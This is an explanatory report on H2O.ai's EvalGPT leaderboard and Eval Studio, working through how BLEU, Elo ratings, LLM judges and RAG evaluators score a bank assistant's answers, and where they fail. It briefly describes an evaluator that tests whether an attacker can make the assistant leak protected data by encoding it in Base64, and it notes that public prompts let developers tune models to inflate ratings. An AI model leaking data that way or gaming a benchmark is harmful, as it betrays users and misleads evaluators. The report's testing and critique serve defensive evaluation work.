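# H2O.ai's tools for evaluating language models: EvalGPT and Eval Studio

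## What H2O.ai built and the ideas its tools rely on

H2O.ai is a software company in Mountain View, California, that sells machine-learning tools to large organisations, many of them banks. Two of its products measure the quality of text produced by large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and generate text in reply to a prompt. EvalGPT, launched in 2023, is a public leaderboard on which OpenAI's GPT-4 compares the answers of other LLMs. Eval Studio, the later and larger product, tests applications that customers build around LLMs. Since 2025, H2O.ai has offered banks a way to validate such applications before release.

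H2O.ai was founded in 2012, according to the directory of IMDA, Singapore's authority for information technology and media. The company said in a press release, *H2O.ai Breaks New World Record for Most Accurate Agentic AI*, that it had raised $256 million from investors including Commonwealth Bank, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Capital One. Commonwealth Bank and Wells Fargo are also customers. H2O.ai claims on its home page, *The Trusted Sovereign AI Platform*, that its users include more than 200 of the Fortune 500 and eight of the top ten banks. These user counts cover all of its software, not just the evaluation tools.

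Customers might use these tools to choose a model, to decide whether an application is good enough to release, or to check whether it still works some months later. *H2O LLM EvalGPT* (Neppalli, Singhal and Malohlava, 2023) presents the leaderboard as an aid to choosing a model for a business task, such as summarising bank reports. H2O.ai claims more for Eval Studio, offering it to developers, testers, business users and regulators for decisions about deployment and use (documentation, *Core features*).

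Evidence that is enough for one of these decisions may not be enough for another. To choose a model, a bank only needs to rank the candidates by how well they answer. It needs more than a ranking to release one, because the best of five models may still misstate a fee in one answer out of ten. To monitor a model, the bank has to compare results over time, since customers start to ask about new things and the bank rewrites its policies. H2O.ai added a check of this sort in February 2026. According to the *Change Log* of its H2O Sonar library, the check measures how far the average question has moved from the average of an earlier period. The check covers only questions, so a large shift is a reason to test again but doesn't show that the answers have got worse.

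### From a leaderboard to a banking product

H2O.ai announced EvalGPT on 19 July 2023. According to the *h2o-LLM-eval* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, a public repository for the code followed on 25 July, and its last recorded change as of August 2025 was in October 2024.

By then the company's attention had moved to testing whole applications. In June 2024 it hired Agus Sudjianto, who in the press release *H2O.ai Taps Agus Sudjianto to Make GenAI Trustworthy* spoke of developing "H2O Eval products" with banking and model risk in mind. On 18 September 2024 came version 2.0.0 of the library behind Eval Studio, which until then had held methods for explaining conventional predictive models. The *Change Log* for that version lists 32 evaluators, Eval Studio's name for components that compute one or more metrics on a set of answers. It also lists a test suite taken over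 from EvalGPT. (The library has carried two names, H2O Eval Studio and H2O Sonar, and its version numbers run separately from those of the product.)

On 6 March 2025, AIwire carried H2O.ai's announcement of its offer to banks under the title *H2O.ai Introduces Model Risk Management Framework for GenAI in Regulated Industries* (2025). Model risk management (MRM) is the banking practice of documenting, independently testing and monitoring models to limit harm from their errors. *New Model Validation Capabilities Ensure Transparency, Compliance, and Trust in AI*, H2O.ai's own copy of the announcement, calls this the industry's first MRM framework for generative AI and names fourteen financial institutions whose staff the company had trained, including Barclays, HSBC and UBS. Training a bank's validators doesn't mean the bank relies on the product, and the announcement contains no results from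 a bank that did.

According to Eval Studio's *Release notes*, H2O.ai extended its MRM workflows to more model providers in August 2025. In January 2026 it added a tool that compares evaluation results and suggests the best model, along with tests for agents, which are LLM systems that carry out tasks in several steps. In November 2026 H2O.ai shipped Eval Studio 1.3.21 with its hosted platform. The *H2O AI Managed Cloud release notes* for that month list it under "Predictive AI components", although it tests generative systems, and describe no change to it.

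On its website, H2O.ai now presents Eval Studio as part of *Enterprise h2oGPTe*, its system for answering questions from a customer's documents and running agents. The product page mentions Eval Studio under "Govern", as the place to evaluate the system's answers. H2O.ai therefore sells both an assistant and a tool for evaluating it, although Eval Studio can also test systems that run on Amazon Bedrock or behind OpenAI-compatible interfaces.

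### A bank's assistant, piece by piece

Suppose a bank gives its customers an assistant that answers questions about its policies. An LLM on its own would answer from its training text, which is unlikely to include the bank's current terms. The bank therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first retrieves passages from a document collection and an LLM then answers from them.

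A customer asks, "Do I pay a fee if I repay my personal loan early?" The system searches the policy documents and finds a passage in the chapter on personal loans. It gives the LLM the question and this passage, which is called the retrieved context, and the LLM writes a reply.

Most such systems search by meaning and not only by keyword, and for this they use embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which ranges from -1 to 1 and depends on the directions of the two vectors but not on their lengths:

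cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the question has the vector (3, 4) and the passage on personal loans has the vector (4, 3), their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage on branch opening hours with the vector (4, -3) has a similarity of 0 to the question, because the dot product is 12 - 12 = 0, so the system retrieves the passage on loans.

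To test the assistant, someone at the bank has to write down what it should have replied, which is called the expected answer or ground truth. In this example, it is "The bank does not charge a fee for early repayment." H2O.ai notes in its glossary, *Key terms*, that for a RAG system the ground truth may include the documents the system should have retrieved as well as the final answer.

The reason is that a RAG system can go wrong in two places, the search and the LLM's reply. Suppose the search returns a passage from the chapter on fixed-rate mortgages, where the bank does charge for early repayment. This is an easy mistake because the two chapters share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings are close together. Working correctly from the wrong passage, the LLM replies, "The bank does charge a fee for early repayment." The retrieved context supports that reply, but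 it is false for this customer. A tester who compared the reply only with the retrieved context would pass it. Comparing it with the expected answer would reveal the error, provided the comparison method can tell the two sentences apart.

### Why counting shared words goes wrong

The older methods of comparison count words. BLEU, devised for machine translation, measures the overlap of n-grams (runs of one or more consecutive words) between a machine's output and a set of human references, as Raschka explains in *Machine Learning Q and AI*. ROUGE is a related family of metrics developed for evaluating summaries. Its simplest member, ROUGE-1, counts single words. The version below is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer.

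Both metrics run from 0 to 1. Here is how they score three replies against the expected answer, "The bank does not charge a fee for early repayment":

| Reply | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can pay off your loan ahead of schedule at no cost. | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| There is no fee for early repayment. | Yes | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The bank does charge a fee for early repayment. | No | 0.95 | 0.67 |

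The false reply scores higher on both. The expected answer contains all nine of its words, seven of its eight word pairs, five of its seven triples and three of its six runs of four. BLEU takes the geometric mean of those four fractions, about 0.75, and multiplies it by a penalty of about 0.89 because the reply is one word shorter than the expected answer, giving a score of about 0.67. The first reply is correct but shares no words with the expected answer, so it scores zero. No pass mark can accept the correct reply and reject the false one, because any mark low enough to pass the first also passes the second.

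Lecture slides on machine translation from the University of Maryland describe the underlying difficulty as "no single right answer". One remedy is to write more references. If the bank added "You can repay early at no cost" as a second expected answer, the first reply would score somewhat higher, but the false reply would not score any lower because it would still match the original reference just as closely.

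BLEU's designers did not mean it for single sentences. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* warns that the metric performs poorly on them and that it accumulates its statistics over a whole corpus. Accidents of wording matter less when averaged over thousands of translated sentences. But the bank wants to know which of its assistant's answers are wrong, and an average over the whole collection cannot identify them. Google Cloud also points out that BLEU does not distinguish content words from function words. In the example, the entire error is a missing "not", which lowers the reply's score about as much as any other missing word in the same position would.

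Word-overlap metrics are still useful. Microsoft's *Textual similarity evaluators*, a guide to its own testing tools, recommends them when the exact wording matters, as with questions that have a fixed answer, and recommends a similarity score from an LLM when paraphrases should count as equivalent. A bank, for example, might reasonably require the exact name of a form. H2O.ai kept two overlap metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, among the evaluators for summaries in its 2024 library.

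### What can take the place of word counts

An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to grade or compare the answers of other models. For the bank's assistant, the prompt would contain the customer's question, the expected answer, the actual reply and an instruction to decide whether the two answers agree in substance. A capable model should accept "at no cost" and reject the sentence that lacks "not". Each verdict requires a call to a model, so every new round of tests adds to the bill. The main weakness is that the judge makes mistakes, including systematic ones such as a bias towards longer answers, and these affect the score without being visible in it.

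Embedding similarity uses the same arithmetic as the search step. The tester computes one vector for the expected answer and one for the reply, and takes their cosine similarity as the score. This method needs the least computing power of the substitutes, because a small embedding model can process thousands of answers on the bank's own computers. It would give the first reply in the table the credit it did not get from BLEU. Its main weakness is that embeddings reflect a sentence's subject more than its truth, so two sentences that differ only by a "not" can have very similar vectors. The confusion that led the assistant to the mortgage chapter can therefore recur when the bank scores the result. Very short answers are also hard to score this way, and since February 2026 one of H2O.ai's embedding evaluators has switched to other metrics when it detects them.

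The remaining substitute is to ask people to judge the answers. Someone who knows the bank's policies would immediately see that the third reply is false, and would notice faults that no one had thought to test for. But at two minutes an answer, 5,000 answers take about 167 hours, roughly a month of one person's work, and the bank would have to repeat this whenever it changed the model or the documents. Neppalli and colleagues had this sort of effort in mind when they called A/B tests, in which a judge picks the better of two answers, potentially "resource-draining". The main weakness of human ratings is that raters disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts, so even this standard contains some noise.

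H2O.ai's products combine human judgment, embeddings and LLM judges. EvalGPT has GPT-4 make the comparisons and also lets visitors run A/B tests by hand. Eval Studio offers both embedding-based and LLM-judge evaluators, and the customer chooses which to use. The MRM offering adds human calibration, which fits the automated scores to a sample of human judgments so that a score can be read as the probability that people would agree. Judging a sample of 200 answers at two minutes each would take less than seven hours. The bank would then be assuming that the relation between scores and human verdicts in that sample also holds for the other 4,800 answers.

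## Ranking models against each other with EvalGPT

EvalGPT rates models only relative to one another. GPT-4 reads two models' answers to the same prompt and scores both, and a program combines the results of many such comparisons into one rating for each model.

### The tournament

Neppalli and colleagues compare every pair of models on the same 60 prompts, so no model can rank higher by getting easier questions or facing only weak opponents. GPT-4 judges each pair of answers. Ten models make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, which require 2,700 judgments at 60 prompts a pair. An eleventh model adds 600 more, and 20 models require 11,400 in total.

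The program shuffles the order of the games to keep the schedule from influencing the ratings. It also randomly chooses which answer GPT-4 receives as Model A's and which as Model B's. This guards against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

The judge is GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The exact version matters because OpenAI updates its models. LMSYS is a research group that runs a site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Its 2023 update on the site, *Chatbot Arena*, gives the March version of GPT-4 a rating of 1,201 and the June version 1,152. LMSYS could not rule out that a change in its visitors caused the difference. But if the judge changed that much between two editions of a leaderboard, their ratings would be hard to compare.

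GPT-4 must also show that it understands the task and explain its scores in detail. The site displays the explanation, so readers who doubt a verdict can check it for mistakes.

### From wins to ratings

The Elo system comes from chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B - rating of A) / 400))

If A is 200 points ahead, this gives 1 / (1 + 10^(-0.5)), or about 0.76. A lead of 100 points predicts 64% wins, as *Chatbot Arena compares chatbots side by side* (2023) notes. After each game the program corrects both ratings:

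change in rating = K × (actual score - expected score)

The actual score is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. The update factor K sets how far one game can move a rating. According to EvalGPT's README, *H2O Large Language Model (LLM) Evaluation* (2023), the calculation "closely follows" the one in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023). LMSYS's code, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces, starts every model at 1,000 and sets K to 4. An underdog 200 points behind then gains 4 × (1 - 0.24), or about 3 points, by winning, and the favourite loses the same amount. If the favourite wins, it gains only about 1 point and the underdog loses about 1.

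Because each update starts from the current ratings, the order of the games affects the final ratings. For example, if one model wins the first 30 of 60 games and its opponent wins the last 30, the opponent finishes about 30 points ahead, even though each won half the games.

EvalGPT uses bootstrapping to reduce the effect of game order on its Elo ratings. In each of 1,000 rounds, it draws a new sample of games from the full list with replacement, so some games occur more than once and about 37% are left out. It computes Elo ratings for each round, and the leaderboard shows each model's median rating, which the order of games in any one round hardly affects.

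LMSYS used a similar method until December 2023, when it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the ratings that make all the recorded results most probable, regardless of their order. Elo updates ratings after each game, which suits chess players because their strength changes, but the strength of a model with fixed weights does not. LMSYS got almost the same ranking from both methods, so using the older one probably had little effect on EvalGPT's ranking. However, LMSYS found that its earlier margins of error had been too wide because they included the noise from reordering the games.

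### Many games, few prompts

A flaw in EvalGPT's design also makes its margins of error too narrow. In a ten-model tournament, each model gives 60 answers and plays 540 games, so each answer is used in nine games. A model that misreads a prompt will probably lose most of those nine, but resampling individual games treats each loss as separate evidence. By contrast, visitors to Chatbot Arena bring their own questions, and LMSYS had 27,000 votes on them by late May 2023.

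*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error then has to account for clusters of related results. This correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

The table below shows how this could affect a model that wins 60% of its 540 games, equivalent to a lead of about 70 points over an average opponent. The effect depends on how strongly the nine verdicts on each answer correlate.

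| Correlation among the nine verdicts | 95% range for the win rate | Lead over an average opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 56% to 64% | about 40 to 100 points |
| 0.5 | 51% to 69% | about 5 to 140 points |
| 1 (identical) | 48% to 72% | about -15 to 170 points |

In the last row, the model may be no better than average. Running more bootstrap rounds would not help, because every round draws from the same 60 prompts. The remedy is to resample whole prompts, each with all its games. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 100 prompts in its experiment.

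There is even less evidence for claims about particular industries. H2O.ai announced that the leaderboard would show which models are good at summarising banking documents, and that it used data from finance, law and banking. Suppose ten of the 60 prompts concerned banking and a model answered seven well. The 95% range for its true success rate would be roughly 40% to 89%. The usual formulas are also least reliable for samples this small. *Position* (2025) advises against standard confidence intervals below a few hundred questions, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that cluster corrections understate the error when there are few clusters.

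The README lists categories for document summarisation and for answering questions from documents "with ground truth" as planned work, which further weakens the banking claim. EvalGPT therefore launched without a dedicated category for the task that H2O.ai advertised. A bank choosing a model for its policy assistant would learn little about how the candidates handle its documents.

With 60 prompts, EvalGPT probably could not tell neighbours on its leaderboard apart. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports how well two other tests separated 20 leading models, counting two models as separated if their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench, which LMSYS introduced in 2023, has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 grades each answer on a ten-point scale. It separated 22.6% of the pairs of models. Arena-Hard, a newer test with 500 prompts, separated 87.4%. These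 figures do not transfer directly to EvalGPT, which compares answers in pairs, and Arena-Hard also gained from harder prompts.

### How far GPT-4's verdicts can be trusted

Adding prompts would improve the ranking only if the judge were reliable. The evidence available at launch came from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which Neppalli and colleagues cite. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. According to the same work, LLM judges may favour the first answer, the longer answer or their own answer, and they grade mathematics poorly.

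Agreement of 80% or more sounds better than it is, since two judges who guessed would also agree some of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on 541,000 judgments and reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

On MT-Bench, judges with about 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance agreement explains only part of this gap, because if chance agreement is a third, as Norman and colleagues suggest, 85% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.78. However, the 85% figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa appears to include them. The judges therefore seem to disagree with people largely over answers that people find equally good, which are common when two models are close in quality.

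EvalGPT's randomization addresses position bias, which LLM judges still show. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to name a winner. Reversing the order changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent.

The bias also varies with the task. Norman and colleagues found only a slight effect in Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, classed 908 of the same model's comparisons as biased. The model picked the second answer both times in 794 of these comparisons and the first answer both times in one.

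Randomizing the order of the answers keeps the judge's position bias from favouring either model overall, because each gets the favoured place about half the time. But position can still make individual verdicts wrong, which pulls the ratings together. If one model would win 76% of its games against another without this bias, a gap of 200 points, but position alone decides 30% of the verdicts, it will win about 0.7 × 76% + 0.3 × 50% = 68%, and the gap will shrink to about 130 points. For Arena-Hard, LMSYS had the judge see every pair in both orders, which exposes verdicts that change with the order. Doing the same for EvalGPT would double its judgments from 2,700 to 5,400.

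Randomizing the order of the answers does not correct a judge's preference for longer ones. When LMSYS instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024 to explain things in as much detail as possible, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23% to 30% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and from 28% to 41% with Claude 3 Opus. An instruction to be "chatty" also lengthened the answers but barely changed the win rates, so the judges may have been rewarding detail, which people often like too. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they tried only one set of judging instructions. They did not test EvalGPT's judge, GPT-4-0613, so the older evidence is the better guide to EvalGPT.

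Self-preference, a judge model's unfair bias towards its own answers, is hard to show because those answers may simply be better. Yang and colleagues therefore had two other models grade the answers and kept pairs whose grades differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in comparable pairs from other models. Across 20 models, the difference ranged from +0.31 to -0.23. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured those of others. More capable models were not reliably fairer.

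Whether the judge knows who wrote each answer may matter more. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task without right answers and found that judges did not favour their own selections when they did not know who had made them. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score even when the label was false. A leaderboard should therefore hide the models' names from the judge. Hiding names may not remove a preference for the style of related models, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats as separate from a judge's preference for its own text. A preference for related models would matter most for EvalGPT if GPT-4 had to rank other OpenAI models.

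One way to test whether a judge favors models from its own family is to change the judge. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge on Arena-Hard, the ranking changed. Three Claude models gained between 11 and 17 points on a 100-point scale, but Yi-34B, from an unrelated company, gained more than 23. Claude was a more lenient judge in general, so self-preference cannot explain all of the Claude models' gains.

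Repeating the test with the same judge would not have revealed position bias. Qwen 3 8B, the most position-biased judge that Norman and colleagues tested, was also the most consistent, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. For the same reason, a stable median over 1,000 bootstrap rounds does not show whether GPT-4 judged fairly. Two of EvalGPT's developers later raised objections to LLM judges.

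### What outsiders can check

H2O.ai made most of the material for such checks public. The site shows all 60 prompts, every model's responses and GPT-4's evaluation of each pair. The code has an Apache 2.0 licence and comes with a copy of the database and two notebooks. One notebook runs any missing comparisons with a judge of the user's choice, and the other calculates the ratings. A sceptical bank could rerun the tournament with a different judge, or change the second notebook to resample prompts instead of games.

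Because EvalGPT's 60 prompts are public, a developer can tune a model to them and raise its rating without improving it at anything else. The same risk applies to Eval Studio, where H2O.ai later reused the prompts.

Openness matters more because H2O.ai had its own models in this field. LMSYS's June 2023 table lists H2O-Oasst-OpenLLaMA-13B with an MT-Bench score of 4.63 out of 10, 23rd of 31 models. The text of EvalGPT's launch post does not name the models on the leaderboard, so it is unclear whether H2O.ai ranked its own. A company that ranks its own models also chooses the prompts, the judge and the competitors, and readers need the published responses to see whether those choices helped it.

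Visitors could also judge models on a page headed "Which is Better: A or B?", which shows a prompt with responses from two models and asks which is better. Neppalli and colleagues presented this as a way to keep automatic and human evaluation aligned, but neither their post nor the README reports how often visitors agreed with GPT-4. A modest number of votes would have been enough to estimate this. If visitors agreed with GPT-4 in 80% of 200 randomly chosen games, the margin of error would be under six percentage points. Specialist questions would need expert voters, since LMSYS had already cautioned that ordinary visitors struggle to judge difficult answers.

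H2O.ai promised weekly updates and said users would soon be able to submit their own models. In August 2025, ten months after the last recorded change to the code, the README still listed model submission as planned work, along with the two document categories and FreeWilly2, a model from the summer of EvalGPT's launch.

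## Testing an application with Eval Studio

Unlike EvalGPT, Eval Studio scores each answer individually, using questions and documents that the customer supplies. A bank can therefore test its policy assistant, including the document search, without comparing it to a second model.

### One evaluation from start to finish

H2O.ai's guide *Evaluation flow* divides the work into four steps. The bank first connects Eval Studio to the system that runs the assistant, which H2O.ai calls a model host. For an assistant built on h2oGPTe, this takes an API key and a web address, as *Tutorial 1A* explains.

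The bank then creates or imports a test suite, which contains prompts, expected answers and, for a RAG system, the documents to search. A test case can also include a condition, which lists terms that the answer must contain. In the example in *Evaluating RAGs and LLMs*, the expected answer is "Brazil revenue was 15,969 million" and the condition requires both "15,969" and "million". H2O.ai supplies a library of more than a million test cases, but the bank has to write its own cases to test its loan terms.

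In the third step, the bank picks the tests, LLMs and evaluators, and starts the run. According to *Create a new evaluation*, the bank can reuse an existing document collection instead of building a new one. A new collection with only the chapter on personal loans would make the search too easy. The collection must also include the mortgage chapter that misled the assistant earlier, or the test can't catch the mistake.

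Eval Studio sends each prompt to the assistant and records the reply and the retrieved context. The evaluators score these records, and the bank reads the results in the fourth step. A leaderboard shows each model's average on each metric. Below it, Eval Studio lists "problems", such as an average on the wrong side of a threshold, and "insights", such as the prompt that most models answered badly. The bank can also download an HTML report with a breakdown of errors and the execution logs. *Core features* mentions prompts with empty contexts as another finding. These are worth reading first because the assistant had no passage to answer from.

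The Python library H2O Sonar does the scoring, and Eval Studio adds a web interface and manages long-running jobs. Developers can also call the library directly, for example to repeat a test whenever they change the assistant, and can add their own evaluators. The evalgpt.ai test suite that came with version 2.0.0 lets a bank run EvalGPT's prompts through its assistant, but those prompts don't cover the bank's policies.

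### Choosing evaluators

H2O.ai's reference page, *Evaluators*, describes more than 40 evaluators. The choice depends mainly on whether the bank has expected answers, whether the system uses RAG and whether the scores must be reproducible. These are some of the options for a policy assistant:

| Evaluator | Compares | Expected answer needed? | Method | Reproducible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | Reply and expected answer | Yes | LLM judge and embeddings | No |
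| Answer semantic similarity | Reply and expected answer | Yes | Embeddings | Yes |
| Context recall | Expected answer and retrieved context | Yes | LLM judge | No |
| Faithfulness | Reply and retrieved context | No | LLM judge | No |
| Groundedness | Reply and retrieved context | No | Embeddings | Yes |
| Hallucination | Reply and retrieved context | No | Specialised model | Yes |

The mix-up with the mortgage chapter shows how two of these metrics complement each other. Faithfulness is the share of claims in the reply that the judge can infer from the retrieved context. When the assistant answers a question about a personal loan from the mortgage chapter, its single claim follows from that passage, so it scores 1. Context recall is the share of sentences in the expected answer that the judge can trace to the retrieved context. Here it is 0, because the mortgage passage doesn't support "The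 bank does not charge a fee for early repayment." Together, the two scores suggest that the search caused the error.

The RAGAS evaluator, named after the open-source library behind it, combines these two metrics with answer relevancy and context precision, which measures whether the useful passages rank first. It takes the harmonic mean of the four scores, which low scores pull down more than they would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 0.65 and an ordinary average of 0.73. The bank still needs the four separate scores to know what to fix.

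Search evaluators that work without expected answers are more likely to give high scores to the wrong passages. Mean reciprocal rank gives a question 1 point if the first passage is relevant, 1/2 if the first relevant passage comes second, and so on. By default, a passage counts as relevant if one of its sentences has a similarity of at least 0.7 to the question. A mortgage passage about early repayment would probably qualify, so the search would get full marks even though the passage comes from the wrong chapter.

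### What reproducibility does and does not provide

H2O.ai lists 26 evaluators as reproducible, meaning that they give the same scores for identical input on the same CPU. If a bank uses one of these and the score changes after an update, it knows that the difference comes from the recorded data. An LLM judge may give a different score even if the answers stay the same.

A judge can also become unavailable. In October 2026, H2O.ai dropped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models from h2oGPTe's default list, according to the *H2O AI Managed Cloud release notes*. A bank that used one of these models as its judge would have to ask an administrator to restore it, or switch to another judge and no longer be able to compare new scores with old ones.

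A reproducible score can still be wrong every time. BLEU will always score the false reply about the fee at 0.67 and the correct "at no cost" reply at 0. An LLM judge would probably get both right on most runs, despite the biases that affect EvalGPT. Reproducible evaluators are good for detecting change, but the bank needs other evidence that they measure what it cares about.

The assistant itself can be inconsistent even when the evaluator is reproducible. In October 2025 H2O.ai added a self-consistency evaluator, which uses ROUGE to compare several replies to the same question. Suppose the assistant replies once that the bank does charge a fee for early repayment and once that it does not. These replies have opposite meanings, but they score about 0.95, far above the default threshold of 0.75, because the evaluator measures consistent wording and they differ by only one word.

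### Answer correctness, worked through

For answer correctness, an LLM judge sorts statements into those that the reply and the expected answer share, those that only the reply contains (extra) and those that only the expected answer contains (missing). The evaluator computes an F1 score from the counts and combines it with the embedding similarity of the two texts:

F1 = shared / (shared + 0.5 × (extra + missing))

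answer correctness = 0.75 × F1 + 0.25 × similarity

Suppose a customer asks how early repayment works. The expected answer contains five statements: there is no fee, the customer can repay at any time, the app accepts the payment, the bank needs three days' notice, and interest stops on the day of repayment. The reply includes the first three, omits the other two and adds that the bank will send a confirmation letter. F1 is then 3 / (3 + 0.5 × 3), or about 0.67. With a similarity of 0.90, answer correctness is 0.50 + 0.225 = 0.725, just under the default threshold of 0.75.

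That seems fair for a reply that leaves out the notice period. But the formula gives every statement equal weight. If a longer reply gets nine of its ten statements right but the fee wrong, the judge should count the wrong fee as an extra statement and the correct fee as a missing one, so F1 is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90. With the same similarity of 0.90, the reply scores 0.90 and passes.

The formula also penalises helpful additions. If the expected answer has three statements and the reply contains all three plus three other true statements, F1 is again 0.67 and the reply fails with 0.725. Expected answers should therefore be about as detailed as a good reply.

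To check a critical fact such as the fee, the bank can add a text-matching condition, which may use AND, OR, NOT and search patterns. The condition "no fee" OR "not charge" rejects "The bank does charge a fee for early repayment." It also rejects the correct reply that ends "at no cost", so someone has to think of the likely phrasings in advance. The bank shouldn't leave the condition blank. According to the *Change Log*, since March 2025 the text-matching evaluator has treated a blank condition as requiring an exact match with the expected answer, if there is one, so almost any paraphrase would fail.

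### Groundedness and the missing "not"

The groundedness evaluator uses embeddings to find, for each sentence of the reply, the most similar sentence in the retrieved context. The score is the lowest of these best matches:

groundedness = min over reply sentences (max over context sentences (similarity))

If a reply has three sentences with best matches of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.55, its groundedness is 0.55, below the default threshold of 0.75. The mean of the three is 0.78, which would pass. The minimum is safer because one invented sentence is enough to mislead a customer. Eval Studio also identifies the least grounded sentence for a reviewer to check. However, a polite closing line can make an otherwise sound reply fail because it has no counterpart in the policy documents.

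*Evaluators* describes this metric as determining whether the output is factually correct, but similarity cannot establish that. Suppose the search finds the right passage, "The bank does not charge a fee for early repayment", and the assistant replies that the bank does charge one. This reply may still pass because embeddings can miss a "not". H2O.ai acknowledges that comparing embeddings is "less accurate for nuanced similarities" but publishes no results for negated sentences. A bank could test this by negating 50 sentences from its own policies and counting how many score above 0.75 when compared with the originals.

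Natural language inference models address this weakness more directly because they are trained to predict whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A good model should classify "does not charge a fee" as contradicting "does charge a fee", despite the similar wording.

Eval Studio's evaluator for summaries applies this method using SummaC, a technique that scores how strongly each source sentence entails each summary sentence. The simpler version of SummaC takes the best score for each summary sentence and averages the results, while the other combines the scores with a small trained network. Averaging can hide a single bad sentence, a problem the groundedness formula avoids. If nine summary sentences score 0.95 and a tenth contradicts the source and scores 0.05, the average is 0.86, which passes the default threshold. For a bank, it would be better to use the lowest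 sentence score instead of the average.

In late 2024 H2O.ai removed this evaluator from the library's default set, calling it resource-intensive, expensive, hard to interpret and unsuitable for use without a GPU. The product's documentation still includes it.

The hallucination evaluator suits the bank's assistant better. It uses a model from the search company Vectara that processes the retrieved context and the reply together, whereas an embedding model converts each text to a vector separately. This should make it better at detecting a missing "not". Like faithfulness, it can't detect that the search returned the wrong chapter.

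### Privacy, fairness and format checks

Many of the remaining evaluators look for a particular kind of fault. One checks for leaks of personal data by searching for the patterns of credit card numbers, US social security numbers and email addresses. Another looks for security certificates and certain software keys. Pattern matching is fast and reproducible, but it can't find a customer's name or home address in ordinary prose, so H2O.ai also offers an LLM judge for contact information. Patterns can also raise false alarms, for example when the assistant correctly gives the email address of the bank's help desk.

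Another evaluator tests whether an attacker can extract protected data by having the assistant encode it. The evaluator decodes Base16 and Base64 text, then searches the result for forbidden terms or personal data.

To assess fairness, Eval Studio uses one specialised model to score gender, racial and political bias and another to score toxic language, while LLM judges check for sexism and stereotypes. The format checks test whether an answer follows a required JSON structure, whether it is in the same language as the question and whether the model fell into a loop of repetition. If the bank specifies no JSON structure, the evaluator tests only whether the answer is valid JSON. Customers who need a different check can write a prompt for an LLM judge that returns "true" or "false".

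### Thresholds and averages

Most graded metrics have a default threshold of 0.75, although they measure different things. H2O.ai doesn't derive this number from the harm an error would cause. In February 2025 it lowered the toxicity threshold from 0.75 to 0.25, citing "empirical observations and feedback from users". A model with an average toxicity of 0.4 would have passed before the change and failed after it with the same answers. *Evaluators* still gives the default toxicity threshold as 0.75, so a bank should set the threshold itself and record it with the results.

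Some default thresholds cannot separate good answers from bad ones. Perplexity measures how poorly a small language model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of an average loss that cannot be negative, so it is never below 1. The documented threshold is 0.5, so every answer should fail. For the GPTScore metrics, which are also better when lower, the threshold is infinity, so no finite score can fail.

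For yes-or-no checks such as personal data leaks, Eval Studio compares a model's average pass rate with a default threshold of 0.5. An assistant that leaked personal data in 40% of its answers would have a pass rate of 0.6 and, going by the documentation, would not trigger a problem for the model as a whole. The report would still show the individual failures. A bank would presumably want to investigate even one leak, so it would need to set the threshold to 1.

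Averages can hide failures on graded metrics as well. If the reply with a groundedness of 0.55 is one of ten and the other nine score 0.90, the average is about 0.87.

Some scores are also easy to read backwards. H2O.ai describes the fact-check metric as the percentage of false information detected, but higher is better. In the instructions for the AI agent that does the checking, 1.0 means that the answer passed. A higher "hallucination" score is also better. The fact-check is also limited for a bank because the agent may search the internet, where internal policies are missing and old terms may still be online. The bank can give the agent a collection of its own documents, but that collection is empty by default.

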